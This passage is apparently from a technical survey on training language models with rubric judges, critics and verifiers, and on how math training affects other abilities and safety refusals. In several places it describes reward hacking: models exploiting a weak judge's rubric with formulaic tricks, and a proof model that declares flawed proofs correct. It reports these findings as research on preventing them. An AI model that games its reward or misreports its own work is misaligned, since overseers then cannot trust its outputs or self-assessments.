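Developers can get a warning that the panel's score has stopped improving without running the panel. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely the same model was to write those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns the rubric's requirements. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking at about the point where the panel's score peaked, while the training reward kept rising. The two points were within 100 training steps of each other in all four main runs.

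### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defends against formulaic tricks by removing a random share of the rubric's items at each training step before calculating the reward, always keeping at least three. A trick that satisfies one item, such as opening every answer with a tidy list, then earns a reward only some of the time. An answer that is better on many items usually still scores higher, whichever items remain. In a given step, the method scores all the answers to a question with the same reduced rubric, because GRPO compares them with one another.

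GPT-4o-mini judged the Qwen3 models' answers during training, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, tracked quality on separate benchmarks. In ordinary training on medical rubrics, the 8-billion-parameter model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge climbed to 72%. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for that model, where "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

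| Items dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout raised the late score by up to 7 points in science. The largest gain in medicine was 3 points, with a 4-billion-parameter model. Dropping 60% of the items did slightly worse than dropping none, probably because the remaining items no longer covered everything that matters.

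Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. In science, ordinary training stopped at its peak would have scored 67.5, about ten points more than dropout achieved late in training. Stopping at the peak therefore helps more, if developers can recognise it. Dropout reduces how far the score falls when training stops late, and it needs no extra calls to a judge. Each setting had only one training run, so the smaller differences could be chance.

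Near-duplicate items weaken the protection. If two items both reward clear organisation and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped items with similar wording and dropped each group together, which improved results further in both subjects and at all three model sizes. They also tested the opposite method, which gives more weight to the items that best separate a model's answers. It finished at 27.0% in medicine, below ordinary training. Such items may be the ones the model is learning to exploit.

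### Kimi K2 as its own critic

Gunjal and colleagues used an outside judge. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had its model Kimi K2 (2025) judge itself. K2 has about a trillion parameters, of which it uses 32 billion for each token. The announcement on Kimi, the company's website, gives a research report as a typical example of work that no program can check. The training has five steps:

1. During SFT, developers include preference data so that K2 starts out as a competent judge.
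2. K2 writes several answers to an open-ended prompt.
3. Acting as the critic, K2 compares the answers in pairs against a set of rubrics and ranks them.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the higher-ranked answers more probable.
5. Meanwhile, K2 also answers questions that a program can check, and the results continually update the critic.

The rubrics include general values that apply to every conversation, items that people wrote for particular situations, and rules against known tricks. One rule forbids opening with praise for the user's question, and another forbids explaining why the answer is a good one. Most rubrics lack rules like these, which check that something is absent. Moonshot acknowledged that they have a drawback, since a critic that penalises hedging may favour confident answers even when the right answer is uncertain.

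In the fifth step, K2's critic changes along with its solver. That arrangement led to collapse in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, but here checkable questions give the critic a steady supply of outside evidence. The hope is that a critic that stays accurate on mathematics and code will also stay accurate on essays. Moonshot reported improvements in creative writing and in understanding what users want, but published no comparison with a critic that lacked these updates, so the transfer is plausible but unproven. In the DeepCritic tests, the models that specialised in mathematics were worse critics even of mathematics.

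Moonshot's later *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes judges that write an assessment before scoring, and extends their use from conversation to coding, web search and producing documents. Where a program can check the result, that check still supplies the basic reward, and the judges score finer qualities, such as whether an answer has the right level of detail. Moonshot also uses several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task, so that the model cannot adapt to just one.

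### Proofs

For proofs, the standard is clear and the difficulty lies in applying it. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to find faults in written proofs without a reference solution. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or gaps 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. They then used reinforcement learning to train a *verifier*, which lists the problems in a proof and predicts its score. If the verifier predicts s′ and the mathematicians' score is s, its reward is

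1 − |s′ − s|

With this reward, a verifier that correctly gives a flawed proof 0 earns full reward even if the faults it lists are imaginary. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues added a second critic, the *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the listed faults exist and justify the score. They trained it on a set of the verifier's criticisms that mathematicians had rated. They then multiplied the expression above by the meta-verifier's rating to get the verifier's new reward, so a correct score with invented faults earned little.

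The average quality of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The meta-verifier both measured that quality and supplied part of the training reward, so the rise may overstate the real improvement. The verifier's scores did not become more accurate, but better criticisms matter because the model uses them to repair its proofs.

The next step was to train a model to write proofs. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded accurate self-assessment as well as good proofs:

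R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assigned score) × (quality of the self-criticism)

The verifier scores the proof, and accuracy is 1 minus the difference between that score and the one the model gave itself. The table assumes full marks for the quality of each self-criticism, which is generous to the inaccurate ones.

| Verifier's score | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
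| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model always gets a higher reward for admitting a failure than for hiding it, but a bad proof with an honest assessment still gets a lower reward than a half-right one. The model's best strategy is to find and fix faults before finishing.

As the model improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, so the verifier needed new training data. Shao and colleagues automated most of the labelling. The verifier examines each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every criticism by majority vote. If enough confirmed criticisms agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no criticism is confirmed, the proof gets a score of 1. Unclear cases go to mathematicians or are discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and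 in spot checks its scores agreed well with expert opinion. The process works because it is easier to confirm a reported fault than to find one. The same advantage lets a model learn from judging its own answers.

Human experts graded the finished model's best proofs. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the best human score was 90. These results took a lot of computation, since the model started each problem with 64 proofs and 64 assessments of each proof, then went through up to 16 rounds of revision. The model used the same weights to write and judge proofs, and for every problem it fully solved, its proof had passed all 64 of its own checks. This is strong evidence that a model can judge its own work without a reference answer, at least after mathematicians have taught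 it to recognise faults.

### Critics that earn credit for useful advice

An essay can't be verified like a proof, but we can still test whether a criticism helped improve it, and good criticism can fail to help. In a preliminary test in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026), replacing a small critic with a larger one produced criticisms that a judge rated more highly, but the model revising the text followed them no more closely and its drafts improved little more on average. Replacing the revising model made a much bigger difference.

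They therefore train a critic for one particular solver:

1. The solver writes a draft, and the critic writes four different criticisms of it.
2. The solver revises the draft once for each criticism.
3. A separate judge reads the draft, the criticism and the revision together. It considers whether the criticism identifies a real weakness, whether the solver followed it, whether that aspect improved, and whether the revision still fits the task. It then gives a score from 1 to 10.
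4. GRPO trains the critic on these scores.
5. The trained critic helps the solver revise more drafts. Where another judge prefers the revision, DPO trains the solver to prefer it to the draft.

The process then repeats with the improved solver, whose weaknesses have changed. Critique-RL, described earlier, also rewarded a critic for its effect on revisions, but it needed an exact check of the final answer.

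Kim and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-8B as both solver and critic. These are its scores on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks, after DPO:

| Critic | Score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.33 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, without special training | 75.41 |
| Rewarded for criticisms that look good | 75.18 |
| Rewarded when the revision is better | 75.63 |
| Rewarded for advice the solver follows and benefits from | 75.96 |
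| The same, retrained as the solver improves | 76.72 |

Most of the gain comes from training on revised drafts, since every critic added about three points. The more careful reward added only 0.33 points over rewarding a better revision, and retraining the critic added 0.76.

A separate test shows that the content of the advice matters. Before the solver was trained, revising with the critic's advice raised scores by 2.78 points, compared with 0.97 for revising with no advice and 0.55 for revising with advice about a different text. So about a third of the immediate improvement came from having a second try. Advice also worked best when the critic had been trained for the same solver. That critic raised the final score by 3.63 points, while one trained for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised it by 2.29.

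Training still depended on an outside judge, because GPT-OSS-120B, a model about 15 times the size of the solver, supplied all the rewards. Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 of the revisions, and it chose the same best candidate as GPT-OSS-120B for 89.5% of prompts. Three university students also compared answers to 50 writing prompts without knowing which model had written them. By majority vote, they preferred the solver trained with the useful-advice critic on 42 prompts and the original solver on three. They preferred the version with the retrained critic on 36 prompts and the version without it on five.

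## Does training on mathematics help or harm other abilities?

Models trained on mathematics often get better at science and coding too, but many score much worse on tests of conversation and instruction following. It is hard to tell from ChatGLM-Math how much of this comes from the mathematics, because Xu and colleagues mixed general data into the training. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined the question more directly in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They surveyed more than 20 published reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and then trained one base model on mathematics questions alone.

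### The Transferability Index

Huan and colleagues used 12 benchmarks, four in each of three groups: mathematics, other reasoning (science, coding, planning and health exams), and tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions. For each benchmark they calculated a relative gain:

gain = (score after training − score before) / score before

The Transferability Index compares the average gain in one of the other groups with the average gain in mathematics:

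TI = 100 × (average gain in the group) / (average gain in mathematics)

An index of 100 means the group improved by the same proportion as mathematics. A negative index means the group got worse while mathematics improved.

In the survey, all nine models trained with SFT had a negative index on the non-reasoning tasks, while five of the six trained with reinforcement learning had a positive one. On the other reasoning tasks, eight of the nine SFT models and all six reinforcement-learning models had a positive index. Reasoning ability usually carried over with either method, so the methods differed mainly on the non-reasoning tasks.

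The survey cannot show that the training method caused this difference. Seven of the nine SFT models began as instruction-tuned chat models, which had a lot of instruction-following ability to lose. All six reinforcement-learning models began as base models, most of which had less.

The index is also unreliable when scores are low. The highest value on the non-reasoning tasks, 104.5, belongs to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that got slightly worse on two of the four tests. Its index is high mostly because its score on a conversation test rose from 0.3% to 1.3%, which counts as a gain of more than 300%. The model's base version scored zero on two mathematics tests, so a relative gain can't be calculated for them, and the published index matches the formula only if those tests are left out.

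### One base model, three kinds of training

In the controlled experiment, Huan and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics questions. They trained one with GRPO, rewarding correct final answers, and the other two with SFT on solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, keeping only solutions that reached the right answer. One SFT copy trained on solutions with long reasoning, and the other on solutions that answered more directly.

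| Test | Before | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, direct answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (health exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (conversation about a text) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
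| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning improved every score in the table, although instruction following barely changed. SFT on long reasoning nearly matched reinforcement learning in mathematics and science, but it lowered coding by almost 8 points and instruction following by 27.

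The paper reports that the reinforcement-learning model averages 60.0 on the four other reasoning tests, but its individual scores on those tests average 51.0. Its lead over the model trained with SFT on long reasoning, which averages 45.3, is therefore less than 6 points instead of nearly 15.

This model's relative gains on the four mathematics tests were 3.28, 3.09, 0.45 and 0.21, an average of 1.76. Its relative gains on the non-reasoning tasks, CoQA, MC-TACO, IFEval and HaluEval, were 1.82, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.14, an average of 0.52. Dividing 0.52 by 1.76 gives an index of about 29%. CoQA, where the base model scored only 10%, accounts for almost nine-tenths of that.

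ACPBench distorts the index for other reasoning even more:

| Index for other reasoning | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, direct answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 68.6 | 741.5 | 79.6 |
| Recalculated from the scores | 85.7 | 741.5 | 83.9 |
| Recalculated without ACPBench | −0.5 | −24.9 | 15.0 |

The raw scores are a better guide than the index, which divides by the gain in mathematics. This model had the smallest gain, so dividing by it produced the large value of 741.5. The published 68.6 is identical to the same model's ACPBench score, so it may be a copying error. With ACPBench removed, only reinforcement learning shows any transfer to other reasoning, and the amount is modest.

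### Lost ability or lost format?

Some of these scores are too low to reflect ability. HaluEval uses yes-or-no questions, so guessing should get about half of them right, yet both SFT models scored below 4%. They must have failed to give answers the marking program could read.

Qwen3-14B, the chat model Alibaba built on the same base, shows how large this effect can be. Users can switch its long reasoning on or off without changing its weights. In the tests by Huan and colleagues, it scored 90.5 on IFEval with reasoning off and 42.9 with it on. Its HaluEval score fell from 70.7 to 5.5. The copy that learned long reasoning through SFT had scores close to those with reasoning on, 42.3 on IFEval and 2.3 on HaluEval, so it may have lost little beyond the ability to answer without thinking aloud.

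In one published example, the model must repeat the request word for word before writing anything else, then write a resignation email. The SFT model broke the rule by thinking aloud first, then repeated itself for more than 3,000 tokens and never wrote the email. A user would count that as a failure, even if the model still knows how to write one.

Thinking aloud does not explain everything. The copy that learned from direct answers scored just as badly on IFEval, with 41.4.

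The experiment is also weak evidence against self-critique pipelines. Its SFT stage filters answers as rejective fine-tuning does, but the answers come from a different, larger model, and the training mixture contains no everyday data, unlike ChatGLM-Math's. The SFT runs also used a learning rate 50 times that of the reinforcement-learning run, which alone may have made them change the model more.

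Stopping training early could also matter. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that other abilities first decline during SFT on long reasoning, then recover and surpass their original level. Stronger models improved across a wide range of abilities, while weaker ones trained on the same data gained little or got worse. Huan and colleagues trained for only one and a half passes through their data, so they may have measured their SFT models during the decline.

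Other experiments found much smaller losses. *What Should SFT Learn?* (2026) compares four modified versions of SFT on mathematics. The average on four general benchmarks was 56.1% before training and between 54.4% and 55.9% afterwards.

### Counting the answers that change

An average score can hide losses, because a model that forgets one fact and learns another scores the same as before. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore compared answers question by question in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They measured the share that turned from right to wrong, which they call forgetting, and the share that turned from wrong to right, which they call backward transfer.

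Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 four-option questions right before training and 70 afterwards. The drop of 10 could mean that 15 answers turned wrong and 5 turned right. Some of those changes would be luck. If the model guesses whenever it does not know, its 20 wrong answers imply about 6.7 lucky guesses, since one guess succeeds for every three that fail. After training it gets 30% of questions wrong, so about two of those lucky guesses should turn wrong by chance. Subtracting them leaves 13 forgotten answers. The same correction reduces the gains from 5 to 3. (The paper applies its correction to a raw loss of 10% with the same accuracies and gets about 6%, but its formula gives 8%.)

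Harmon and colleagues applied this to nearly 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public benchmarks. The table shows three models after training for reasoning. Each cell gives the percentage of questions lost, then the percentage gained.

| Field | QwQ-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.5 / 22.5 | 2.2 / 34.3 | 13.1 / 15.1 |
| Logic | 2.8 / 11.8 | 4.4 / 19.7 | 16.8 / 8.4 |
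| Science and technology | 2.2 / 13.8 | 4.6 / 18.5 | 17.1 / 7.2 |
| Liberal arts | 3.1 / 6.3 | 7.6 / 12.7 | 23.7 / 5.0 |
| Knowledge | 13.2 / 9.0 | 20.1 / 9.3 | 25.4 / 4.1 |
| Culture | 15.7 / 2.9 | 19.3 / 5.6 | 27.0 / 3.4 |
| All fields | 5.4 / 10.3 | 8.7 / 14.3 | 21.4 / 6.7 |

The first two models gained far more than they lost in mathematics, logic and science, but had net losses in culture and knowledge. The tests in those last two categories cover less than the names suggest. "Culture" consists of two tasks, judging whether sentences about sport are plausible and recommending films. "Knowledge" includes counting objects and answering questions about short stories. The liberal arts questions, which cover subjects such as history, law and philosophy, are a better test of what a model knows, and both models improved on them overall.

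Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct is the exception, with heavy losses in every field. Harmon and colleagues read its answers and found that it often ignored the prompt and sometimes produced random text in several languages, which they blame for most of the losses. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B started from the same mathematical model and lost much less, so starting from that model does not make such heavy losses unavoidable.

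Unlike Huan and colleagues, Harmon and colleagues saw little difference between SFT and reinforcement learning and grouped them together. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the tests used. One SFT model, s1.1-32B, appears in both studies. It lost 3.9% and gained 6.2% on the multiple-choice questions, but its IFEval score fell from 79.1 to 52.8. In the multiple-choice test, the model has to think step by step and put a letter on the last line. This suits a model that has learned to reason at length, but many of the instructions in IFEval do not.

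### Forgetting that vanished with a different prompt

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found a clear example of apparent forgetting. They fine-tuned models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek, using more training examples from mathematics than from any other subject. All 12 versions they checked did worse than the original on common-sense questions, with a deficit of 3.0 points. When they repeated 300 of the questions and asked for only a letter as the answer, the deficit became a gain of 1.7 points.

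The results with the changed prompt suggest that the models still had the ability but expressed it badly in long answers. However, the change is not a neutral control for every subject, because asking for only a letter lowered the original model's score on logic questions to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

Many of the fine-tuned models' answers also lacked the final line that the marking program needed. One released model left it out of 24% of its answers and scored 83.3% in mathematics, compared with 92.9% for the original. Among answers with the line, the fine-tuned model scored 95.8% and the original 96.0%. The gap in common-sense scores shrank less, from 6.6 points to 4.0. This comparison may overstate the fine-tuned model's ability if it tends to omit the line on harder questions. Reinforcement learning later reduced the share of answers without the line to 2.5%, while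 a control run with random rewards showed no such improvement.

Scores also varied with the random seed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and its average scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. A difference of several points between two single training runs may therefore be due to chance. The 27-point fall on IFEval in the Qwen3-14B experiment is much larger than this variation, but the gaps of a few points between its methods may be due to chance.

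### Instruction following

Reinforcement learning on mathematics does not always preserve instruction following. In the survey by Huan and colleagues, DAPO-Qwen-32B's score on IFEval fell from 83.8 to 59.8. The score of LIMO-32B, which was trained with SFT on a small dataset, fell only from 79.1 to 75.9. The amount and kind of data evidently matter as well as the training method.

Mathematics can even help when training includes instruction following. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) found mathematics problems a useful addition to reinforcement learning aimed at complex instructions, apparently because they encouraged deeper reasoning.

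Reasoning models also often fail to follow instructions about the reasoning itself. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested whether they obey requests about the language, format or length of their working. Even for the best open model, fewer than 25% of the reasoning texts complied, and compliance fell as the problems got harder. These results concern reasoning models in general, so mathematics training alone may not be responsible.

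### Factual accuracy

Several comparisons suggest that reasoning models invent facts more often. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compared models such as DeepSeek-R1 with versions that had no large-scale reasoning training, and found more false answers on three benchmarks, though on one of them, HaluEval, unreadable answers can look like ignorance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that reasoning models find it harder to decline questions that have no answer. However, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning reduced invented facts, while either one alone tended to increase them.

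Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, identified one way that training on mathematics could harm other abilities. In mathematics, a model can try a wrong idea, notice the mistake and still reach the right answer. Reinforcement learning then rewards the whole text, including the mistake. If a model does the same with a factual question, it might write that Mount Everest is in Arizona, correct itself, and earn a reward for text that contains the false statement.

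Researchers trained six open models with GRPO on factual questions and collected false statements from answers that had earned a reward. They turned each statement into a multiple-choice question and checked how often the model chose it before and after the relevant training step. The rate rose by 4.83 percentage points on average, compared with 0.17 for false statements about questions outside the training set. The models memorised retracted statements almost as strongly as the others. The models also became 7.23 percentage points less likely to abstain when asked about the rewarded false statements.

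The experiment applied a training recipe from mathematics to factual questions, so it does not show that training on mathematics questions makes a model less truthful. Choosing a false statement from a list is also easier than producing it unprompted. However, rejective fine-tuning could carry the same risk if it keeps every text that ends with a correct answer. A critic that penalises false steps would reduce the risk if it also penalises false steps that the model later retracts.

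### Safety

SFT on harmless mathematics can weaken a model's refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned two small chat models on GSM8K and found that they became substantially less safe, though training on harmful examples reduced safety more. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* also reports that models were less safe after SFT on long reasoning, even where other abilities improved.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, compared SFT with reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check. They gave the models 1,418 harmful or provocative prompts and used another model to score each reply from 0 (safe) to 4 (most harmful). The average score rose by 0.83 after SFT and fell by a negligible 0.02 after reinforcement learning.

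They offer a mathematical reason. As in the derivation of DPO, ideal reinforcement learning multiplies the probability of each kind of answer by a factor that grows with its reward. If safe and unsafe answers are equally likely to earn the reward, the share of safe answers stays the same. But a real model uses the same parameters for mathematics and refusals, so training on mathematics can still affect safety.

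The average of −0.02 also makes reinforcement learning look safer than it was for chat models. Three of the six models in that average started without instruction tuning, and some of those already gave very harmful replies. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct allows a fairer comparison because both methods started from it. Weighted by the number of prompts, its harmfulness score rose by about 0.2 after reinforcement learning on mathematics, compared with 0.6 and 1.1 in the two SFT versions.

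### Transfer, format and knowledge

A benchmark score can change because the model reasons better, because it answers in a different form, or because it has lost knowledge. Telling these causes apart takes different kinds of evidence.

Transfer of reasoning is easiest to see in models that could already answer in the right form. The base model in the controlled experiment could not always do so, which makes its gains in science and coding hard to interpret. The s1.1-32B and LIMO-32B models started from a capable chat model and were trained on small reasoning datasets. Harmon and colleagues found that, after this training, s1.1-32B got 7.6% of science and technology questions newly right and 3.3% newly wrong, while LIMO-32B got 7.2% newly right and 2.3% newly wrong. Transfer therefore seems real, but these net gains of 4.3 and 4.9 points are much smaller than the gain of nearly 12 points for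 QwQ-32B, which started from a base model.

Format effects tend to be large and easy to reverse. The planning score in the controlled experiment rose from 10.7 to between 65 and 70 with all three kinds of training, which suggests that the model mainly learned how to give its answer. The 17-point rise on C-Eval in ChatGLM-Math is probably a format effect too. Lost abilities can also return quickly. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), later instruction training suppressed the reasoning of a model that had trained on repeated solutions. A single training update then raised its accuracy from 59.3% to 84.7%, far too quickly for it to have relearned the mathematics.

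If a model has lost knowledge, it should still fail when the question comes in a form it can handle. The best candidate for such a loss is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba made by continuing to pretrain a general model on a huge amount of mathematical text. Harmon and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt to show it how to answer, but it still lost 20.0% of the liberal arts questions and gained only 1.6%. A coding model built from the same base lost 7.0% and gained 2.2%. LIMO-32B was trained much more lightly, by fine-tuning on a small dataset, and it gained more liberal arts questions (4.7%) than it lost (2.6%).

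## Why do some training methods erode old abilities less than others?

How much a model forgets may depend less on what it learns than on how much training changes its behaviour. Most tasks have many good solutions, some of them close to what the model already does. According to the leading explanation, training on the model's own current answers leads it to a nearby solution, while training on answers from another source can change it much more. The evidence for this is good but mixed. The learning rate also matters a great deal, and the size of the change does not always predict how much the model forgets.

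### Two ways to be right

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured the distance between the original model and the trained one as KL(old‖new), their divergence on questions from the new task. Suppose that half of the time a model solves the race-track question by subtracting one circumference from the other, a tenth of the time it solves it by multiplying 2.5 by π, and the rest of the time it gets it wrong. Training could produce either policy below, and both are right 99% of the time.

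| | Subtracts circumferences | Multiplies 2.5 by π | Wrong | KL(old‖new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Policy A | 0.825 | 0.165 | 0.01 | 1.18 |
| Policy B | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 3.20 |

Policy A keeps the original five-to-one ratio between the two methods. Policy B replaces the model's usual method with one it rarely used, so it ends up much further from the original model for the same accuracy. SFT could produce Policy B if every example used the short method. Reinforcement learning trains on samples from the model itself, so it mostly reinforces the method the model already uses most.

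Shenfeld and colleagues prove a version of this for filtering. If you sample answers from a model and discard the wrong ones, the remaining distribution is the closest to the original of all distributions that contain only correct answers. Its distance from the original, measured here as KL(new‖old), is −ln of the share of answers that pass. In the example, 60% pass, so the distance is 0.51. A filter that accepted only the short method would pass 10%, for a distance of 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that policy gradients converge to the closest policy that is always right, but this proof relies on assumptions that neural networks generally don't meet.

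### The experiments behind RL's Razor

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. They ran SFT and GRPO with dozens of settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between new-task accuracy and older abilities. GRPO, run without a KL penalty, improved accuracy on the new task and left the other scores nearly unchanged. SFT lost older abilities when it reached similar accuracy. The loss was largest after training on mathematics, where the example solutions came from DeepSeek-R1. On the science questions, SFT showed the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

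To look for the cause, the researchers studied a tiny network that recognises handwritten digits and items of clothing. They trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, and accepted any even digit as a correct label for an even image, so many different policies were equally correct. KL(old‖new) explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The size of the weight changes explained between 34% and 58%, depending on how it was measured. In the language models, KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

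Shenfeld and colleagues also tested this directly on the digit network. They worked out the correct labels closest to the network's original predictions and used those for SFT. The network then forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. So SFT does not have to cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning if its examples are close enough to what the model would have produced.

The advantage of reinforcement learning over SFT could come from its fresh answers or from its use of wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two on the science questions, with these results:

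| Source of the answers | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model as it trains | 1–0 Reinforce: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
| A fixed outside set | SFT: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |

SimPO is similar to DPO but needs no reference model. Forgetting depended heavily on where the answers came from and little on whether they were correct.

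The 1–0 Reinforce run is the closest to rejective fine-tuning, since it trains only on the model's own correct answers and so follows the same gradient. But it draws new answers throughout training, while ChatGLM-Math drew them once. The SimPO result is less relevant to ChatGLM-Math because both answers in each pair came from other models, so it does not show what happens when a model learns from pairs of its own answers.

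### How fresh do the answers have to be?

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested training on answers that a model writes only once, using four Llama and Qwen chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model learned to follow instructions (IFEval), answer general-knowledge questions (MMLU) or solve Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle that asks for an equation reaching a target number. The researchers then measured the average drop on the other tasks, on MATH and on two safety tests.

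One of their methods, Self-SFT, is RFT with an exact check in place of the critic. The original model answers each question five times and is then trained on the correct answers for two passes. The table shows the average drop in points for the two smaller models, with KL(old‖new) in brackets.

| Model and new task | Self-SFT | SFT on answers from a 70B model | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 6.9 (52.4) | 26.2 (61.1) | 1.6 (2.6) |
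| Llama 1B, knowledge | 34.6 (39.3) | 28.9 (48.4) | 0.3 (4.1) |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic | 25.3 (796.7) | 24.2 (1254.7) | −0.6 (70.6) |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 3.0 (25.0) | 6.2 (47.8) | 0.6 (1.5) |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 14.0 (3.0) | 11.9 (9.2) | 0.5 (0.4) |
| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic | 19.5 (896.1) | 29.5 (846.6) | 0.9 (34.9) |

GRPO hardly affected the other tasks. Self-SFT often damaged them seriously, and in three of the six rows it did more damage than SFT on another model's answers. Training a model on its own answers apparently gives little protection if they were all generated before training began.

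The larger models show the same contrast between SFT and GRPO. When Llama 3.1 8B learned the arithmetic puzzles by SFT on outside answers, it gained 25.5 points on them and lost 36.4 elsewhere. With GRPO it gained 60.4 points and lost nothing elsewhere. Its conversational win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to zero after SFT, but was 42.0% after GRPO. The zero probably means the model no longer replied in a usable form, so the score may overstate how much ability it lost.

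The answers do not need to be completely fresh to limit forgetting. Chen and colleagues also had the model write a new set of answers only at the start of each pass through the questions. In tests on instructions and general knowledge with the two Qwen models, this version of SFT matched or beat the accuracy of SFT on outside answers, with little or no forgetting. They did not test it on arithmetic. SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run also caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself.

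Their simulations suggest a limit to this protection. They represented old knowledge and the new task as two separate peaks in a distribution. Reinforcement learning moved the new peak and left the old one intact, while SFT took probability from the old peak to cover the target. But when they placed the target further away, reinforcement learning also caused forgetting.

### The learning rate may matter more

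Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, found almost no benefit from on-policy text when they held everything else fixed. They trained Llama 3.2 1B to match an 8-billion-parameter teacher's probabilities for each next token, using text generated either by the student as it trained (on-policy) or by the teacher. They varied the learning rate separately.

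The learning rate affected forgetting much more than whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points, while at 0.00005 it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. With one of the two loss functions tested, the higher rate did not teach the new task any better. At equal learning rates, the teacher's text usually led to slightly less forgetting, but on-policy text, which the student wrote itself, helped the student solve harder versions of an arithmetic task.

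This result weakens any comparison in which the methods used different learning rates, including the Qwen3-14B experiment, where the rate for SFT was 50 times higher. It also helps explain the size of the losses in the table above, since Chen and colleagues trained those small models at a learning rate of 0.0001.

The learning rate does not fully account for GRPO's advantage, though. Chen and colleagues list one learning rate per model, with no separate rate for GRPO, and Shenfeld and colleagues compared the best results from a range of rates. At a lower rate, Self-SFT forgot less but failed to reach the same accuracy, even with more passes over the data. The student in Piskorz and colleagues' experiment may have learned enough at a low rate because a teacher's full set of probabilities contains much more information than one example answer.

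### Where distance fails as a predictor

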